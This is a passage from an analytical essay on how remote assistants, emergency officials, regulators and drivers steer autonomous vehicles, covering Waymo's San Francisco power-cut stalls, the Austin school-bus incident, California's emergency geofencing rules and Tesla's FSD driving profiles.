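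An example with invented numbers shows why the trouble could start so abruptly. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 questions a minute, almost every car gets an answer straight away. At 150, the queue grows by ten questions a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. A new question then waits more than two minutes for an assistant, although demand is only 7 percent above capacity. One assistant for 43 cars is enough only while the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of them send the same question at once.

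The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with cars. Only 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Because the total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an assistant.

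More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the vehicle. The percentage is also a poor measure of harm, because harm depends heavily on where a car stops. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

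People trying to report these cars also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, who said dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. California has since limited how long such callers may be kept waiting.

Having assistants in the Philippines probably mattered little that evening, although much of the argument afterwards was about them. An extra tenth of a second of delay makes almost no difference to a stationary car waiting minutes for a free assistant. Waymo's director of product management told the city's supervisors that location had "no implications" for the failure, and the company's own timeline supports him on this narrow point. The number of staff was a more serious problem, and Waymo would not say how many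 it had added.

### A setting for the whole area

Waymo's filing describes two remedies. An internal alert now warns staff when cars' questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can respond earlier. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives every car there more context, so it sends fewer questions.

The second remedy replaces hundreds of separate answers with a single setting, which is probably closer to changing a priority than anything an individual assistant does. Before the change, each uncertain car put caution first and waited, whatever was happening behind it. Now a car in a marked region can go ahead in more cases without asking. It is unclear from the filing whether the software accepts more uncertainty there, which would be a change of priority, or simply treats the power cut as evidence that the signal is dead, which would be a better-informed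 decision under the old priority.

Either way, somebody has to notice the problem and mark the right area, and the setting only helps with power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled again among the crowds and traffic around San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Mayor Lurie asked the state to require companies to show that their cars can cope with unusual conditions before deploying them at major events.

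### The school bus in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came too late. Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a car got an answer and the answer was wrong.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a wide two-way street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to wait. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

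The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly, and it moved after a person gave it false information. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered as they did. The wording of the question may have contributed, since it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car had no way to tell which.

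Neither a missing American driving licence nor an outdated picture from a slow connection seems a promising explanation, though Markey asks about both in his report. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff did not cause the error. The signals were on when the car stopped and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The assistant may have had a blurred or partly blocked view, or may simply have been careless.

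Waymo's school-bus problem also shouldn't be blamed on remote assistants in general. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes before the company recalled its software in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). After the recall, Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reported a further case on 25 March. In November, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was reviewing whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

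NHTSA describes cars that slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. This fits what happened on 12 January, but it is unclear how many of the other cars had first sent a request to remote staff. If many had, better software would solve only part of the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Who is driving

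Waymo says the car remains in charge, and that the remote assistant only provides one more piece of information, which the software can reject. It also points to a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's practices met the industry's guidelines for remote assistance and checked that they did not amount to remote driving.

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, rejects this argument in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that being in charge of a task is different from performing it, and that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He notes that nobody doubts that a person pressing an accelerator pedal is a driver, even though the pedal is also "one additional input" to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo car might temporarily count as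 Level 2, the industry's term for driver assistance that a human must supervise, when it requests help.

That label does not fit very well, because a Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and must be ready to brake, while a remote assistant looks at a scene for a few seconds and cannot brake for a child who runs out. Koopman's point about the traffic light is stronger, because reading signals is part of driving, and in Austin the assistant's reading determined what the car did next.

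Waymo's own documents also differ in emphasis. In its letter to Markey, Waymo stresses that the software usually resolves a question before the assistant answers, which makes the advice sound optional. In its filing on the power cut, Waymo says that cars requesting help with dark signals wait until an assistant responds, so at least those requests require an answer.

Markey's report cites the Austin case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. One case shows that this safeguard can fail, but not how often. A car is probably least able to reject bad advice when it most needs help. If an assistant proposes a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car requests help with whether a bus has its signals on, its software could not settle the matter from its own sensors, so it is poorly placed to recognise a wrong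 answer.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often assistants intervene. Waymo said the raw number was a trade secret and also immaterial, because many requests resolve themselves. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If assistants answered one question per 1,000 miles and got one answer in 1,000 wrong, they would give about four wrong answers a week. At one question per 50 miles and the same error rate, they would give about 80. Outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer, or whether both are far off. Koopman's test is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe, and nobody can apply it to the assistants' share of the work without knowing how often they answer questions and how often they are wrong. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is drafting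 legislation.

### When to refuse advice

Programming the car in Austin to reject remote advice more often might have stopped it from following the wrong advice, but it could also have made the car reject correct advice, and most advice is presumably correct.

Suppose remote assistants tell cars 1,000 times that it is safe to go, and are wrong 20 times. The software's checks catch 15 of the 20 mistakes but also reject 49 (5 percent) of the 980 correct answers. The cars then reject 64 answers in total, 49 of which were correct.

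| Checks | Wrong answers followed | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | 49 |
| Strict | 2 | 147 |

With these invented figures, moving from moderate to strict checks prevents three dangerous moves but adds 98 needless refusals, or about 33 for each move prevented. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the moves and refusals involve. Preventing a car from driving past children getting on a bus is worth 33 short delays, but it may not be worth leaving 33 cars stuck in front of fire stations. Someone at the company has to choose how strict the checks are, and that choice sets the priority between caution and movement. The assistant cannot change it, and Waymo treats the specific limits of its system as confidential in its letter.

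Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in San Francisco's fire department, told supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled robotaxi even when firefighters reach them, so crews have to move it themselves. He did not say whether this happens because the software rejects the remote staff's instructions or for some other reason.

A partial solution is for the software to treat "stop" and "go" differently. It can obey an assistant's instruction to stay put without much checking, because a mistake usually results in a delay, but it should check an instruction to go more carefully. California's rules already tend towards this approach, since they require that remote assistants be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. An instruction to stop is therefore more like an override, while an instruction to go is still advice. The weakness of this approach is that a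 stationary car can also cause harm, as the ambulance crew in San Francisco found.

Giving staff direct control, as Tesla does, reduces the risk that a car will sit still when a person knows it should move, but it also removes some of the protection against a mistaken or malicious person. Aurora, for example, argues that an intruder who breaks into its system cannot drive its trucks because the software accepts no remote steering or braking. Tesla compromises by letting the software decide whether to hand over control, but the software could then wrongly refuse when staff have tried everything else. Researchers also use formal models of artificial agents to study how far a machine should defer to a person who may be wrong.

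For a few kinds of question, a company could ask two assistants and let the car go only if both agree. If each were wrong once in 50 times and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 2,500. But they would be looking at the same video, so a poor view could mislead both. The same staff would also have to give twice as many answers, which they could manage for school buses on an ordinary morning but not for every dark signal in a third of a city.

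## Emergency officials who can redirect a robotaxi fleet

Remote assistants work for the company whose cars they advise. Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have also been able to direct driverless fleets. A police officer, firefighter or 911 dispatcher can send the company an emergency geofencing message, and the company must then tell its cars to leave an area or stay out of it. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. It constrains the software by excluding the streets inside the boundary, but doesn't change the weights the software uses to choose among the remaining routes.

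### From Cruise to Assembly Bill 1777

A California State Assembly background paper traces the law to San Francisco in 2023. That August, state regulators let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, expand its paid service to 24 hours a day. Within days, its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, could only suspend or revoke them. It considered that too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human on board, and General Motors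 later stopped funding it.

None of this gave a fire captain any power over a car parked across the street. Assemblymember Phil Ting wrote Assembly Bill 1777 in response to San Francisco's public safety officials, and the governor signed it in September 2024. Ting's office (2024) presented it as a way to act before driverless cars became too common. The DMV adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the companies' new duties towards emergency crews began on 1 July.

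### Sending a geofencing message

The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, lets a wide group of people, including dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, send these messages without a senior officer's approval. They can send the message by any commonly available means and identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates. The sender must state how long the closure will last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend it later.

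An emergency means a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The statute does not mention passengers waiting inside the area or travelling to it.

Officials have to set this up before an emergency. They notify the company that they want to start sending messages, and the company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to give them the information they need. A fire department that hasn't completed this process when a fire starts will have to telephone instead.

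The statute does not specify how a company should check that a message is genuine, and a company that doubts one has only two minutes to decide. Somebody posing as a dispatcher could empty a district of robotaxis, much as a driver with an unauthorized transmitter can turn a traffic signal green. Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting "false vehicle control commands", and they can use the six weeks to agree on contacts and passwords.

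### Two minutes to give the order

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release that announced the rules, describes a closure in which any driverless vehicle already in the zone "must exit" and no others may enter.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives a company that receives a geofencing message two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. The statute has nearly the same wording. This deadline applies only to instructing the fleet, and there is no deadline for clearing the area.

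A company can meet its two-minute deadline for sending an instruction and still have cars in the area several minutes later. Suppose a car has to drive 400 metres to get out, and the company sends the instruction exactly two minutes after the official's message. At 15 mph, the car is out about three minutes after the message. In traffic crawling at 3 mph, it needs about seven. A car approaching at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could be a kilometre away when the official sends the message and inside the area before the company has to do anything.

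The DMV originally proposed a stricter rule. A January draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), still shows the deleted wording, which prohibited driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that had sent the message let them return. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters thought this went beyond Assembly Bill 1777, and the department agreed. The objection seems right as a reading of the statute, because legislators had required companies to give an instruction and had not banned the cars themselves.

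The change also matters when everyone at the scene is too busy to think about robotaxis. The earlier draft would have kept the area closed until somebody reopened it. Under the final rule, the closure ends when the stated time runs out, so robotaxis may return while hoses are still lying across the road. The draft's default was safer, though it would have kept some streets closed longer than necessary.

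A strict deadline for clearing the area, with a penalty for every late exit, would punish companies even when fire engines had boxed in their cars. It might also lead companies to program their cars to squeeze past people or drive over hoses. Requiring companies to report how long each car took to leave would be safer. The DMV can still act against a company whose cars linger, since violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, according to its press release.

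### Moving a single car

A geofence is a clumsy way to deal with a single car, such as one in front of a fire station. For such cases, companies must run a dedicated telephone line, free to public agencies, and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link that connects nearby officials to remote staff within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

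These limits would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold during the December 2025 power cut, when San Francisco's mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive. But they apply only to answering the call, so a company can pick up in ten seconds and still take twenty minutes to move the car.

Some cars have an override system that lets a person at the scene move them. Companies don't have to install one, but if they do, they must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The DMV's draft would have required the system, but the department dropped that requirement after commenters doubted that makers of purpose-built robotaxis, which may have no steering wheel, could let an official move the vehicle. It also dropped a plan to require an individual permit for each remote assistant, after commenters pointed out that assistants do not drive. Firefighters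 facing a robotaxi without manual controls will therefore depend on remote staff whom the DMV has not individually approved.

Driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the statute's voice-link and override requirements, but their operators must still answer the telephone and obey geofencing messages.

A shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026 shows how much difference manual controls can make. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of a Waymo car stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. The car had come to pick up a passenger near the scene. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later, and took nearly another minute to switch off the driving software and drive the car into a parking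 garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

The ambulance crew looked for another route, and police reported no serious consequences. A spokesperson for the local ambulance service said its crews are trained to deal with unresponsive driverless cars. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the obstruction "an unacceptable operational failure". These views are compatible, because the officer followed the procedure and it worked, but the officer had to spend those minutes parking a car instead of responding to a mass shooting.

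A geofencing message would probably not have moved this car any sooner, even if Texas had had California's rules. Someone would have had to send it in the first minutes of the emergency, and Waymo could then have taken another two minutes to respond. The message might have kept other robotaxis away, although some people at the scene may have wanted to escape in one.

### The first months

California's geofencing rule was three days old when Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic. The city may not have been able to send messages under it yet, because even if it had given notice on 1 July, companies would have had until mid-August to supply the necessary information.

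*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reported on 9 July that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, had warned the industry that a vehicle unable to interact safely with first responders endangers the public. The agency told companies to attend meetings by the end of the month and bring solutions. Emergency officials had told the agency that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding", with cars breaking traffic laws and freezing on busy roads.

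That is a serious complaint from people who meet these cars at work, but it is based on impressions rather than measurements. A growing fleet can block more fire engines even if each car behaves as well as before. To tell whether the cars are behaving worse or there are just more of them, NHTSA would need the number of obstructions per mile driven or per emergency call.

In October, San Francisco set a geofence for Fleet Week, an annual waterfront festival. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reports that transit officials barred Waymo from picking up or dropping off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina and closed much of the Embarcadero to its cars. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* quotes officials who based the limits on "lessons learned" from 4 July. A festival that the city plans months ahead is hardly a sudden, unexpected event, so the limits presumably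 rested on some other power or on Waymo's cooperation.

There seems to be no public record of any emergency geofencing message since 1 July, although officials may well have sent some. The DMV's rules do not require companies to report the messages they receive or how long their cars take to leave. Companies must file quarterly reports on immobilised cars, including whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle, but only for cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. A robotaxi that stayed beside a burning building for ten minutes and then left on its own would not appear in these reports.

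### The DMV's own limits on a fleet

The April rules also gave the DMV the intermediate options it had lacked with Cruise. It can now reduce the number of cars a company runs, restrict them to certain areas, roads, hours or weather conditions, or require a person on board. These restrictions are separate from geofencing and take much longer to impose, but they can last for months.

| | Emergency geofencing | DMV restriction |
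|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A dispatcher, police officer or first responder | The DMV |
| Reason | A sudden emergency | A problem with the company's operations |
| What it limits | Access to one area | Fleet size, area, roads, weather, hours or driverless operation |
| When it starts | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes | Immediately, if there is an imminent hazard |
| When it ends | At the stated time, unless an official extends it | When the DMV is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem |
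| How the company can object | The statute provides no procedure | It can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile |

The DMV used this power on 11 November 2026, when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 six days earlier. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also described an incident on Highway 280, where a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

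The DMV cited a pattern of "recurring incursions" into construction zones that had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Videos of Waymo cars driving through freeway construction zones had circulated in May, and the company suspended its freeway service. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported in late July that the cars were about to return with software updated to better handle construction and emergency closures. The closure on Highway 101 came just over three months later.

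The DMV does not have to wait for a car to hit a road worker, because the January draft defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and nothing collided, but the DMV still had to judge how likely it was that a car would hit a worker. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that the software was making a repeatable mistake.

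Waymo also paused freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It can still test on California's freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its vehicles can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV has therefore made freeway access depend partly on how the cars behave around emergency crews, which probably gives Waymo a stronger reason to improve than any single geofencing message could.

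The DMV's response is an encouraging sign for the new rules. In 2023, it had to choose between taking away Cruise's permit and negotiating. This time, it closed one type of road to Waymo's cars within a week, while they kept carrying passengers on city streets.

### Notices without fines

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the software was driving. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the car seemed dangerous.

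In its press release, the DMV describes this as citing companies for moving violations, but the companies are not fined. According to the Assembly's background paper, the rules set no penalty and don't make clear what, if anything, the DMV will do. A human driver who ran a red light would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

Ting's office said the notices had a different purpose, to collect enough data for the DMV to adjust permits when necessary. The DMV can respond to a notice by demanding information about the incident, and can suspend the permit of a company that does not answer. But after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report itself. The rules do require a copy for the DMV when an officer issues a notice without stopping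 the car, and extending that requirement to traffic stops would fix most of this problem.

In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a city supervisor wanted to penalise companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations. In October, Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reported that the state will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

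The car in Austin blocked the road for less than three minutes, far below the half-hour threshold, and a company could have ten such cases in a night without owing anything. The threshold gives a company a reason to send someone to collect a stranded car, but very little reason to prevent the short obstructions that matter most to an ambulance crew. A fine that rose with each minute would do more to prevent them, but it would also punish companies for brief stops that no driver could have avoided.

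### Texas and Congress

Texas has relied more on approving fleets in advance. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets. Crews can learn from a plan what to expect from a company's cars, but it is less useful in situations nobody planned for, when officials most need to be able to give new instructions.

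A federal bill would spread California's approach to other states. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin, would require standard emergency procedures and a 24-hour hotline, and would let public officials digitally block driverless cars from emergency zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, July 2026).

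Waymo supports the bill, saying that minimum guidelines would give the industry and emergency services a consistent framework. Officials said the company already carries out many of the measures. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, welcomed the support but said "a lot of these things are already in place" in the city. This should temper expectations for the bill, because San Francisco's crews were among those that complained to NHTSA. A hotline and a geofence help firefighters deal with a car that is in the way, but they do not help the car recognise a fire scene.

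National rules could also settle whether federal vehicle law overrides some of California's design requirements. A commentary on Inside Global Tech suggests that it may, including for the two-way voice link, because NHTSA regulates how vehicles are built. The same argument is harder to make against geofencing, which concerns where a company sends its cars. If a court struck down the voice link requirement, officers would still have the telephone line, but they would have to know which company to call and explain which of its cars was in the way.

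## Driving styles chosen by the person in the car

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets while the owner watches the road. The owner picks one of five driving styles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and can switch mid-journey by rolling a small wheel under one thumb. A fire captain in California, by contrast, can keep robotaxis out of a street but cannot make them drive more gently elsewhere. Choosing a driving style is probably the closest that ordinary people come to adjusting a machine's priorities in city traffic.

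### What the profiles change

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, gives each profile a single sentence:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the limit | Not described |
| Chill | Not described | Slower lanes, very few changes |
| Standard | Normal, matching the traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes |

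The software bases the car's speed on the profile, the posted limit, the speed of nearby vehicles, navigation data and records from other Teslas, so "Hurry" does not correspond to a particular speed.

The manual's descriptions don't mention following distance, an obvious measure of caution. According to Cristovao, who covers Tesla's software updates, Tesla's first three profiles, released in 2021 as Chill, Average and Assertive, did change it. The current software still keeps a gap to the car in front, but the manual page lists no way for the driver to set it.

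Tesla does not seem to have published how its software uses a profile. *Article 39*, Tesla's case for approval in Europe, describes a neural network that learned by imitating good human drivers. A profile could be an input to that network, a cap on the speed it may choose, or both. Release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* suggest that it is at least partly a cap, since a more assertive profile brings a higher maximum speed. A reviewer for Teslarati found that after one update, cars set to Hurry would not go more than 10 mph over the limit on freeways, until a later update improved this. The car's priorities therefore changed from one month to the next for drivers who had chosen Hurry, even though they hadn't changed the setting.

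Before October 2025, the driver could choose both a profile and a maximum speed, which an earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes as a percentage above the detected limit. Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* relays a Tesla engineer's explanation that, on highways in 2024, Chill stayed in the slower lanes, while Hurry moved to the faster ones and drove closer to the chosen maximum. The profile therefore acted like a weight and the maximum like a constraint. Tesla then removed the maximum and made the thumb wheel select the profile, so a driver can no longer choose brisk lane changes while keeping to the speed limit.

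Some Tesla owners want to be able to set the car's maximum speed again. A columnist for Electrek (2026), who now uses FSD only on the highway, wrote in July that a driver who is accountable for the speed should be able to set it. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, replied to such complaints in August that maximum speed control is "an anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common but bad solution. Teslarati quotes him as saying that Tesla is working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. A learned preference may save the driver from adjusting settings, but it is harder to check than a number on a screen. A car that learned from how its owner uses the accelerator could end up speeding without anyone having chosen that.

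Drivers cannot switch off the cabin camera that checks whether they are watching the road. If they ignore repeated warnings, the software disables itself for the rest of the drive, and five such "strikeouts" suspend it for a week. The car's display highlights the objects the software is currently prioritizing, but the driver cannot reorder them.

### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020 Tesla released software that let its cars roll through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver must halt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filled in, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. First, the function had to be on in the car's profile settings. The car also had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby, and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on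 every road into the intersection. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

The 2021 Average and Assertive profiles both allowed rolling stops, according to InsideEVs. A driver who chose Average for its lane changes therefore also got rolling stops, which Green Car Reports noted are illegal in most states.

NHTSA met with Tesla twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided to disable the function through a software update. The recall covered all 53,822 vehicles with the software, whether or not their owners had the setting on.

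Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. Elon Musk, its chief executive, insisted that "there were no safety issues" because the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022). He was right about the speed, and the conditions were stricter than those many human drivers apply, but two of them depended on what the car detected. If its cameras missed a cyclist, the software treated the intersection as empty and the car rolled on, even though a full stop would have given the cyclist some protection.

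A year after the setting was removed, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software, partly because they still made incomplete stops and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Regulators have to deal both with cars that someone has configured to break traffic laws and with cars that break them because they drive badly.

### "Mad Max"

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving mode called "Mad Max", a name it had first used in 2018 for aggressive lane changes. Electrek reported that within a day people had seen cars in the new mode rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the limit. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reported on 24 October that NHTSA was seeking information from the company. The agency also said the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic safety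 laws.

No public finding about the mode seems to have followed. NHTSA has had a wider investigation open since 7 October 2025, described in its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, mostly involving cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. By December the agency had 80 reports and sent Tesla eleven questions in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). NHTSA's definition of the suspected defect does not mention speeding. For each incident, the agency asked for the software version, the warnings given and the driver's inputs, but not for the profile the driver had chosen.

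That was a missed opportunity, because NHTSA wants to know whether an attentive driver has time to intervene, and a profile that makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often presumably leaves less time. Tesla obtained several extensions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) granted the last one, which gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to describe its own tests and software changes.

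Tesla's American manual still includes the Mad Max profile, but the default has changed from Standard to Sloth. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported the slower default in January. The software saves the driver's last choice, though, so somebody who tries Mad Max once will get it again next time unless they change it.

Tesla also offers different driving profiles in different countries. When the profiles reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven listed four, without Mad Max. In Europe Tesla offers none of them, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), but drivers there can still choose a margin above the speed limit. In the spring of 2026 Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to vote against Tesla's FSD software unless the company disabled this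 feature (newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues*, 2026). In September Slovenia still became the sixth EU country to approve FSD, by recognising the Dutch approval rather than testing the system itself (The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*).

### Lawful preferences and unlawful ones

Tesla's driving profile setting lets a driver choose among lawful ways to drive, for example by picking Chill to stay in the slow lane. The same setting also lets a driver tell the car to break the law, by picking a profile because it goes 15 mph over the limit.

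American regulators had the rolling stop removed, but they answered reports of speeding, which is also illegal, by reminding drivers of their responsibility. Leaving speed to the driver has some precedent, since ordinary cruise control has always let people set an illegal speed. But cruise control users choose the exact speed, whereas Tesla's software chooses it for a person who selects Hurry. Removing the maximum speed setting made it harder to argue that the speed is the driver's own decision, though legal liability is a separate matter.

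The law is an imperfect guide to risk. Weaving between lanes can be legal and dangerous, and rolling through an empty intersection at 2 mph is illegal but usually harmless. However, other people can rely on the law. A pedestrian at a stop sign expects the car to stop and cannot see which profile its owner has selected.

### Comfort inside, risk outside

There are good reasons to let drivers choose a style. A nervous passenger may want fewer lane changes. A driver who finds the car too cautious or too aggressive will probably stop using the system, as the Electrek columnist did on side streets. Matching local traffic can matter for safety as well as comfort. The Teslarati reviewer complained that Hurry, capped at 10 mph over the limit, routinely held up the cars behind.

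A faster driving style puts people outside the car at greater risk, and they have no say in the choice. A car that covers three miles of city street at 40 mph instead of 30 saves its occupant 90 seconds if it makes no stops. Suppose a child steps out at exactly the distance the car needs to brake to a halt from 30 mph. A car that starts braking at the same point and equally hard from 40 mph will still be moving at about 26 mph when it reaches the child, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

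Human drivers impose this risk on each other every day, and a profile arguably only copies what its owner would have done anyway. But a company can add an illegal option to every car, or remove one, with a single update, and nobody can change human drivers that way. Removing the option would not trap a driver in a real emergency, since the driver can always take over. Taking over is not always the safer choice, though. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported one such case in July.

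A sensible rule would let the driver choose any profile from Sloth to Standard, and go beyond Standard for lane changes, but no profile could override the speed limit or the requirement to come to a full stop. The main objection is that a car obeying the limit among speeding traffic may be less safe than one that keeps up.

Tesla makes that objection in its European application, which asks for permission to exceed the detected limit when the surrounding traffic does. The company examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which the software exceeded the limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it. This is decent evidence that the software keeps to the speed of the traffic rather than driving faster than it, but it doesn't show that the traffic's speed was safe for pedestrians. If enough cars follow this rule, they will mostly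 match each other's speed, and the posted limit will have little effect on them.

### What the safety figures leave out

Tesla's application also reports that major collisions in North America were 40 to 69 percent less frequent with FSD than when people drove Teslas themselves with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, any of which could affect when people choose to use the software. The comparison also does not separate the driving profiles, so it cannot show whether cars crash more often in Mad Max than in Chill.

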